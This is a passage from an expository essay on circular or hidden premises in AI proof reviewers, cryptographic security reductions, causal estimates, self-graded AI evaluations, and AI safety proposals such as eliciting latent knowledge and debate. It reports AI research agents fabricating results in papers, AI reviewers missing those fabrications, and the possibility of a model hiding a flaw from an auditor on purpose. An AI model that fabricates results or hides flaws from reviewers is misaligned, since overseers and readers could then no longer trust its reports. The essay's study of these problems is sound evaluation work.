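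The 10% assumption is realistic for unfiltered output, because OpenAI's October release contained results for about one in eleven of the problems it had given its model. At that level, a reviewer that accepts 78.9% of valid proofs would have to reject about 99% of invalid ones for nine in ten of its acceptances to be right.

Rejections are more trustworthy in this example, since 97% of them are right, although someone who rejected every paper unread would be right 90% of the time. An AI reviewer is more useful when it points to a specific fault that a person can confirm, as happened with Masullo's draft on the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

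### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

Running the reviewer several times and accepting a proof only if every run accepts it should catch more faults. Kong and colleagues did this with eight runs per proof, using a verifier they had trained on experts' notes, and tested it on 94 held-out proofs.

| | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| One run | 81.4% | 23.0% |
| Eight runs, all must accept | 79.4% | 15.0% |
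| Eight runs, if their errors were independent | 19% | 0.0008% |

The last row comes from raising the one-run rates to the eighth power. If each run had an independent 23% chance of missing a fault, all eight would miss it in fewer than one invalid proof in 100,000. In the actual results, all eight missed it in about one in seven. The rule also rejected very few valid proofs, though independent errors would have made it reject most of them.

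The runs rarely disagree because they share the same training and read the same text. AI judges of Lean statements also repeat their mistakes. On average, one run accepts 23% of the invalid proofs, and 15 of those 23 points come from proofs that all eight runs accept. More runs will do little about those. Accepting a proof only when all eight runs accept it removes the other 8 points, which is still worth doing, though in a test of 94 proofs that is at most seven or eight proofs.

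Majority voting helps even less. In the Open Proof Corpus, taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy from 89.3% to 90.8%. Repeated runs probably give the same verdict on a circular proof of a well-known theorem, because the model takes the theorem to be true in every run. Varying the model or giving some runs a different task, such as looking only for premises, would be better.

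### How to test a reviewer for this fault

The best way to measure detection is to plant a circular step in a sound proof by replacing its hardest lemma with a disguised equivalent of the conclusion.

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. The usual proof of this theorem depends on Euclid's lemma, by which a prime p that divides a product ab must divide a or b. A tester could prepare three versions of the proof.

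| Version | How the proof treats Euclid's lemma | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | If p doesn't divide a, there are integers x and y with px + ay = 1. Multiplying by b gives pbx + aby = b. Since p divides both terms on the left, it divides b. | Accept |
| Circular | Write a and b as products of primes. Together these primes multiply to ab. Since p divides ab, it must be one of them, so it divides a or b. | Reject, and name the hidden premise |
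| Honest conditional | The paper proves only that factorisation is unique in any number system where factorisations exist and the lemma holds. | Accept as a conditional result |

The circular version reads smoothly, but if p divides ab, that shows only that *some* prime factorisation of ab includes p. To conclude that the factorisation obtained by combining those of a and b includes p, the argument has to assume that ab has only one prime factorisation, which is the theorem being proved. The argument also uses no property specific to whole numbers, so it would apply equally to numbers of the form m + n√−5, with m and n integers, where factorisation isn't unique and the lemma fails.

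This example is too famous to be a good test, since a model may have memorized the standard proof. A useful test needs a larger set of less familiar theorems and a few precautions.

1. Start with proofs that experts or Lean have checked.
2. For each planted premise, write out the derivation from premise to conclusion and the one back, so that there is no doubt about the right answer.
3. Use the same notation and stock phrases in every version. Otherwise a reviewer could learn that "by standard estimates" always marks a planted fault.
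4. Include harmless arguments that look circular, such as inductions and lists of equivalent statements.
5. Count a detection only if the reviewer names the planted premise and explains how it follows from the conclusion.
6. Report false alarms separately for sound proofs and for honest conditional results.

False alarms matter because circular proofs are rare. If 2% of 1,000 papers are circular, a reviewer that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 16 papers that are circular and 49 that are not. A test of the reviewer also needs enough planted faults to measure the detection rate precisely. With 100 planted faults and a measured rate of 80%, the true rate could easily be 8 percentage points higher or lower.

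Some existing benchmarks use "circular" to mean something else. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, added unnecessary steps to sound solutions of school arithmetic problems. Their "circular" steps are true statements that make no progress, such as checking that 3 × 10 = 30 after solving 3x = 30. The solution still holds if such a step is deleted, but a circular proof needs its hidden premise. A high score on that benchmark would therefore show only that a model can spot unnecessary steps.

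Lee and Yu's method of planting steps is still a useful model. GPT-4o wrote most of the planted steps, and Lee and Yu checked a sample by hand. All 30 of the circular steps they checked were as intended, but 4 of 30 in another category were not. Planting an equivalent premise is harder than adding a redundant line, so a person should check every planted premise.

### Asking for premises instead of a verdict

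Kong and colleagues prompted their reviewers to give an assessment, a list of errors and the number of the first faulty step. They also told reviewers to accept a claim only if the proof justifies it, which should help catch some hidden premises. But the prompt has no instruction to compare the premises with the theorem.

A prompt designed for this fault would ask the reviewer to do four things before giving any verdict:

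1. State the theorem in full.
2. List everything the proof uses without proving it, and say where it uses each item.
3. Assume the theorem and try to derive each item from it, naming every other fact used.
4. Check whether each successful derivation really needed the theorem.

A person could check the output more easily than a verdict, by reading a short derivation and deciding whether it works. For the circular proof of Euclid's lemma, the list should include the claim that ab has only one set of prime factors, which is plainly the theorem. However, the model could leave the crucial premise off the list, or raise a false alarm by offering a bad derivation.

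Neither Kong and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues compared a prompt of this kind with one that asks for a verdict, so their results don't show which detects more circular proofs. Two results provide some indirect evidence that asking for more than a verdict helps. Kong and colleagues raised their verifier's true negative rate from 67.3% to 72.1% by rewarding it during training for good reasons as well as correct verdicts. In the Open Proof Corpus, o4-mini gave the human judges a list of possible problems with each proof but no verdict, and the judges reported that this made them faster and better at finding errors.

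Prompting models as they write proofs has had less encouraging results. Guo and colleagues told three models to check their own logic, to avoid vague arguments, or both. Overall accuracy changed by −4.5 to +4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. These prompts were for writing proofs and didn't ask for a list of premises, so they aren't a fair test of the four steps above. A fair test would compare both kinds of prompt on the same model and the same planted faults, with the same number of runs.

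## The same fault in cryptography, statistics and AI safety research

Outside pure mathematics, many arguments depend on premises that nobody can currently prove. Some are conjectures about how hard a problem is, such as the claim that no computer can factor large numbers quickly. Others are claims about the world, such as an estimate of how many accidents a town would have had without speed cameras. A proof assistant can't settle either kind, but a reviewer can still check whether such a premise assumes the conclusion, mainly by asking where the evidence for it comes from.

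### What a security reduction proves

Nobody can yet prove outright that a public-key encryption scheme is secure, because the proof would also show that P differs from NP. Cryptographers instead prove a *security reduction*, which turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard.

Michael Rabin published an especially simple one in 1979. The owner of the scheme multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product N. Anyone can encrypt a number x by squaring it and keeping the remainder on division by N. To recover x, an attacker has to find a square root of that remainder modulo N. Anyone with a program that finds such roots could also factor N:

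1. Pick a random x, and give the program only the remainder of x².
2. The program returns some root y. There are almost always four roots, namely x, −x and two others, and the program can't tell which one we started from. So about half the time y is neither x nor −x.
3. In that case N divides (x − y)(x + y) but divides neither bracket, so the greatest common divisor of x − y and N is one of the secret primes.

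With N = 77 and x = 10, x² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. If the program returns 45, whose square also leaves 23, the difference 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77.

Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring. The converse also holds, since anyone who knows the two primes can find the roots. In a claimed proof of a famous conjecture, such an equivalence would mean the author had made no progress. Here it is a good result, because Rabin was assuming that factoring is hard rather than trying to prove it. He wanted the evidence from centuries of attempts to factor numbers to support his new scheme as well.

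The reduction covers only attackers who see encrypted messages. An attacker who can persuade the owner to decrypt numbers the attacker chooses can use the owner in place of the program in step 2 and learn the primes.

### Assumptions that restate the claim

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) describes a conversation between two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice has designed a signature scheme with very short signatures. To sign a message, she condenses it to a short string with a new hash function, then runs a new scrambling function backwards on that string. Anyone can run the scrambling function forwards to check the signature, but only she can reverse it. When Bob asks what the scheme's security depends on, Alice says it depends on the assumption that someone who has seen many signed messages still can't produce a new one. Bob wonders whether this is any weaker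 than assuming that the scheme is secure.

Alice's reduction is one line long because a forger is by definition someone who produces a new signed message. Alice's premise, like Rabin's, is equivalent to the conclusion, but the only evidence for hers is that nobody has yet forged her signatures.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) warned in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that the field was accumulating assumptions that were complicated to define and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Their main principle is that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction it supports. Otherwise, they feared, cryptographers might end up in the absurd position where "the underlying assumption is that the scheme itself is secure".

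*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) quotes that warning and says that some assumptions are already "a thinly disguised version of the adversary's task". It lists eleven cases in which an assumption turned out to be false or its difficulty was unclear. In one, the designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning an attack should take about 2⁸⁰ steps. Other researchers recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one choice of parameters and 30 minutes for another. In another case, four versions of an assumption about *multilinear maps*, a tool many new schemes relied on after 2013, proved false.

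Koblitz and Menezes also explain why a bad assumption can survive for a long time. If it is stronger than the security of the scheme, a researcher can refute it without breaking the scheme. The designers can then reply that their scheme is intact and publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption. Few people will spend months on a problem when the designers can respond that way, so Koblitz and Menezes prefer problems that are equivalent to an attack on the scheme. Factoring meets that standard for Rabin's scheme, but Alice's assumption also meets it for hers, so an assumption needs to be independent as well as equivalent.

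*Evasive LWE* has a similar history. Learning with errors (LWE) is a well-studied problem about linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. In 2022 Hoeteck Wee added a new assumption, evasive LWE, to build an efficient form of broadcast encryption. Roughly, the assumption is that a certain hint doesn't help an attacker, because the only useful thing to do with it is a multiplication whose result already looks random. Later papers altered the details to suit other constructions.

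In *Evasive LWE Assumptions*, Brzuska, Ünal and Woo showed that three of these variants are false if ordinary LWE is hard. They proposed revised assumptions that restore two of the three affected security proofs, and argued that the third is probably repairable. They later found simple counterexamples to their revised definitions, except when one of the matrices is uniformly random. *Simple and General Counterexamples for Private-Coin Evasive LWE* (2025) then gave a counterexample to every known variant in which some random choices stay secret. A counterexample to an assumption removes the reason the proof gave for trusting the schemes, though it is not an attack on them.

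A hidden premise can also enter through the description of a scheme, as it can through a definition in Lean. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a security proof for the way two Bluetooth devices agree on a secret key. During the exchange each device sends the other a point on a curve, and the owner compares short codes on the two screens to check that nobody has interfered. Lindell's proof assumes that the codes depend on both coordinates of each point, but in the real protocol they depend only on the first. In 2018 Eli Biham and Lior Neumann exploited this difference by changing the second coordinates in transit. In a quarter of attempts, both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew.

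### Why not assume that the scheme is secure?

*On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006), a reply to an article by Koblitz and Menezes, argues against skipping the proof and assuming that a scheme works. Every reduction assumes something, but some assumptions are much easier to judge than others. The security requirements of a real system can be so complicated that nobody can tell by intuition whether the system meets them, or whether any system could.

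Goldreich's best example is the *zero-knowledge proof*, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Such proofs are possible for hard problems if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people find it plausible that one-way functions exist, whereas zero-knowledge proofs for hard problems seem intuitively impossible. The reduction is valuable because it gives people a reason to believe something they would otherwise have doubted. Alice's one-line proof can't do that, since anyone who doubts the scheme will doubt the assumption equally.

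Another reply, the blog post *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, argues that testing can't replace proofs because nobody can anticipate every attack. Wikström (2019) also defends the method in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, provided that people choose the assumptions carefully. The two sides partly agree. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out whole classes of attack and force designers to be precise, and Goldreich wants assumptions to be clear and simple. They disagree more sharply about how far intuition can justify trusting a system without a proof because it resembles one that has a proof.

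### What makes an assumption acceptable

To be acceptable, an assumption should be simple enough to judge, independent of the scheme, and possible to disprove if it is false. Naor made the last requirement exact by asking whether someone could publish a challenge that a successful attacker could solve, with a solution anyone could check.

| Assumption | How to show that it is false | Naor's class |
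|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Factor a published number, which anyone can check by multiplying | Efficiently falsifiable |
| Finding roots modulo N is hard (the RSA problem) | Solve one of a long list of published cases | Falsifiable |
| Finding a new pair of numbers whose powers differ by a given amount is hard, even after seeing many such pairs | Hand over a program for the tester to run | Somewhat falsifiable |
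| Anyone who can produce a certain pair of numbers must know the exponent behind it | No known way | None of these |

The last assumption is hard to refute. It says that for every program producing such pairs there is another that also outputs the exponent, so a critic would have to show that no such second program exists. Naor considers a security proof interesting if it derives a claim that is hard to test from an assumption that is easy to test. Alice's proof fails this standard because her premise and conclusion are the same claim.

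Public challenges work well with AI agents because nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that solved a challenge open for fifteen years. The challenge was to find two different messages with the same output under a weakened, six-round version of Keccak, the hash function behind the SHA-3 standard. The agents found two 638-bit messages with the same 160-bit output, which a computer can confirm in milliseconds. The result doesn't threaten the standard, which uses 24 rounds.

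An AI-written security proof needs much more scrutiny than an AI-written attack. *ShannonProver* (2026) reports that AI agents can now do a substantial part of writing machine-checked cryptographic proofs. Software checks the reduction in these proofs, but a person still has to judge the assumption it relies on.

### Causal estimates

Statistical results have premises too, and papers often compress them into a phrase such as "under the usual regularity conditions". In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) translated five classical results into Lean and traced 32 conditions they need. The usual sources state 22 of them and leave 9 implicit. The remaining one concerns a use of the law of large numbers that the ordinary version of the law doesn't cover, though statisticians have long known how to repair it. Lean can expose such conditions, but it can't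 check whether they hold for a particular dataset.

The most important condition in a causal study is its *identifying assumption*, a claim about what would have happened without the thing being studied. Suppose one town installs speed cameras and a neighbouring town doesn't.

| | Accidents in the year before | Accidents in the year after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Town with cameras | 200 | 170 |
| Town without cameras | 100 | 80 |

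Accidents fell from 100 to 80 in the town without cameras and from 200 to 170 in the town with them. If accidents would have fallen by 20 in both towns without the cameras, the second town would have had 180, so the cameras prevented 10. If accidents would have fallen by a fifth in both towns, the second town would have had 160, so the cameras caused 10. Both calculations use the same data, so whether the cameras appear to prevent accidents or cause them depends entirely on the assumption.

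If there were 170 accidents, saying that there would have been 180 without the cameras is equivalent to saying that the cameras prevented 10. Every causal estimate of this kind contains a premise as strong as its conclusion. As with Rabin's scheme, this is acceptable if the premise has independent support.

Earlier years can supply some evidence. Suppose that a year earlier the town without cameras had gone from 120 accidents to 100. If the other town had gone from 220 to 200, that would favour equal falls in number. If it had gone from 240 to 200, that would favour equal falls in proportion. This is only moderate evidence, because either pattern could have changed the next year. Assigning cameras at random among many towns would be much better, because the two groups would then have had similar accident counts on average without cameras.

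An author who tries both assumptions and reports the one that gives the expected sign has used the conclusion to choose the premise. This may not be visible in the final paper, so a reviewer should ask for the result under each reasonable assumption. An AI agent can easily meet this request, since it can rerun the analysis in minutes, and its logs may record which versions it tried.

### Models that mark their own answers

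An evaluation is circular if the same model supplies both the answers and the answer key. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. When it writes the key, it gets those 80 right again, corrects 5 of its mistakes and repeats the other 15. It scores 95% against its own key. A better model that answers 90 questions correctly, including the 15 where the key is wrong, scores only 75%.

Researchers have seen this kind of inflation in tests of search systems. In an experiment described in *Judging the Judges* (2025), Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz built a search system using the same approach as the AI judge in a 2024 evaluation. Their system scored consistently better with the AI judge than with human assessors. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists this among several related faults, including that language models tend to prefer text they generated themselves.

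AI research agents often contain such a loop by design. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the check on an agent's work as "often endogenous", since the reviewer usually comes from the same family of models. The AI Scientist, an early system that writes whole papers, uses its own automated reviewer to decide which results to keep. CycleResearcher trains its writer to earn high scores from a paired reviewer. Those scores are then weak evidence of the papers' quality, because the training selected for them.

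*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which measures how often AI-written autobiography contains invented scenes, documents the fault in its own data. A language model produced the labels, and the human author ruled on only four critical items. The paper calls this a circularity and adds blind, independent ratings to address it. It also states that an earlier version falsely described the labels as entirely human work, an error an outside reviewer caught. Readers of that version could not have found the circularity from the text, which is a good reason to ask who produced every label.

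The remedy is evidence that the author's model can't influence. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Then all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to the code and logs, and Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. These reviewers weren't independent, since they had also written the papers, but they could check the prose against the logs. The comparison is imperfect because the reviewer changed along with the evidence.

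People who inspected the papers found results that didn't match the agents' own output in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Most of these faults were fabrications or thin experiments, not circular arguments. Newer models have since replaced all three. *VeriLoop* (2026) cites an audit in which AI systems fabricated 21.2% of the claims in their papers and AI reviewers missed 86.2% of the fabrications.

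Using a different model as the judge also helps. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes an automatic method for grading reports, found that its scores held up under a test for circularity because it used a judge from another model family and explicit references to source documents. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes, so a sample of human labels is worth collecting.

### A training scheme that needs a perfect judge

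In AI safety research, the premise is often a component that somebody still has to build. Suppose a lab wants a model that answers honestly even when people can't check the answers, and proposes to reward the answers that a judge marks as honest. This can work only if the judge recognises honest answers to questions that people can't check. Conversely, a lab that had the honest model could use it as the judge, by asking it whether an answer is true. The judge and the honest model are about equally hard to obtain, so the proposal is an equivalent-strength reduction.

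Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center examined this difficulty in their December 2021 report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. The system can predict what the camera will show after any action. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens, the predicted video looks fine, although the system may have inferred that the diamond is gone.

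One proposal is to train a *reporter*, an added component that uses the system's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the right answers for cases they understand. A reporter that passes on what the system has worked out will match those answers, but so will one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters give different answers only when the person is fooled, and people can't label those cases correctly without already having solved the problem.

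Christiano and colleagues went through a series of more elaborate proposals and described a situation for each in which training could still produce the wrong reporter. They presented the problem as open.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to help people judge questions beyond their ability. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who won. In one version, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and the opponent picks one of these to attack. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check.

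This works if the opponent of a false claim can always find a false part. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a 2,048-bit number N is prime because nothing from 2 up to √N divides it. The debater splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. If N is the product of two large primes, one half does. The opponent can tell from quick tests that N isn't prime, but those tests don't find a factor, so the opponent doesn't know which half to challenge. After about a thousand halvings, with the opponent guessing each time, the judge will almost certainly see a single number that doesn't divide N, and the dishonest debater wins.

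The judge could run the same quick test in this example, but many questions have no such test. Beth Barnes and Christiano, both supporters of debate, called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after running practice debates between people. A judge who trusts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw will accept some false ones. If the judge instead believes any opponent who insists there is a flaw somewhere, long, correct arguments will lose. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that the original hope for debate therefore relied on a strong hidden premise, that an honest debater can locate the flaw in any false argument.

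### When isolating the hard part is progress

An author can defend such a reduction by saying that it isolates the hard part of the problem. This is a good defence if the isolated part is more precise or easier to test than the original, and the author says that this part is still unsolved. The defence is weak if the hard part has only been renamed, for example as "a sufficiently reliable overseer".

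*Eliciting latent knowledge* meets this standard. It turned a vague worry about honesty into a question precise enough that a critic can refute a proposal by describing one bad reporter. Researchers could also test parts of it. For instance, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question, and found that simple measurements of the models' internal activity could often recover the right answer. These experiments are easier than the real problem because the researchers knew the right answers.

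Naming the flaw in debate also led to a better method. In 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a version in which one system splits up the claim and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The theorem assumes that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in these estimates don't change the overall answer. It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments, but researchers can study this narrower problem separately from whether debate works.

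The same standard applies to plans for AI agents to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* treats evaluation as one of the main obstacles. People can evaluate the output directly or rely on what they know about the system that produced it. Experiments with a clear measure of success are easier to evaluate than conceptual arguments. If AI systems also judge the research, the plan needs a reason to trust them that doesn't depend on the research they are judging.

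*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that no such reason is possible when a language model judges the output of a language model, however good the judge becomes. That goes too far, because people can measure a judge's accuracy from outside. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) corrupts claims in records of research and asks an AI auditor to find them. An ordinary program then compares the auditor's list with the known corrupted claims, so no model grades the result. This is evidence of how well the auditor finds the kinds of error that people thought to plant, but a model that hid a flaw on purpose might choose another kind.

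### Two questions for any field

A reviewer in any of these fields can ask what evidence supports the premise apart from the conclusion, and what observation would refute the premise alone.

| Premise | Evidence apart from the conclusion | What would refute it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Centuries of failed attempts | A fast factoring method |
| Nobody can produce a new message with Alice's signature | None | Nothing, since any refutation is an attack on the scheme |
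| Accidents would have fallen by the same number in both towns | Similar falls in earlier years | Earlier years in which the falls differed |
| A model's labels are correct | Agreement with blind human labels | A sample on which experts reject the labels |
| A judge recognises honest answers that people can't check | Its record on questions whose answers only the testers know | One of those questions on which a false answer fools it |
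| An honest debater can find the flaw in any false argument | Debates about arguments with planted flaws | A planted flaw that no debater finds |

If the author can't answer either question, the reviewer should mark the premise as unsupported in the premise record and ask the author to state the result as conditional on it. Answering only one may justify more work on the premise. For example, the assumption about knowing an exponent has no practical test, but cryptographers can still look for schemes that don't need it.
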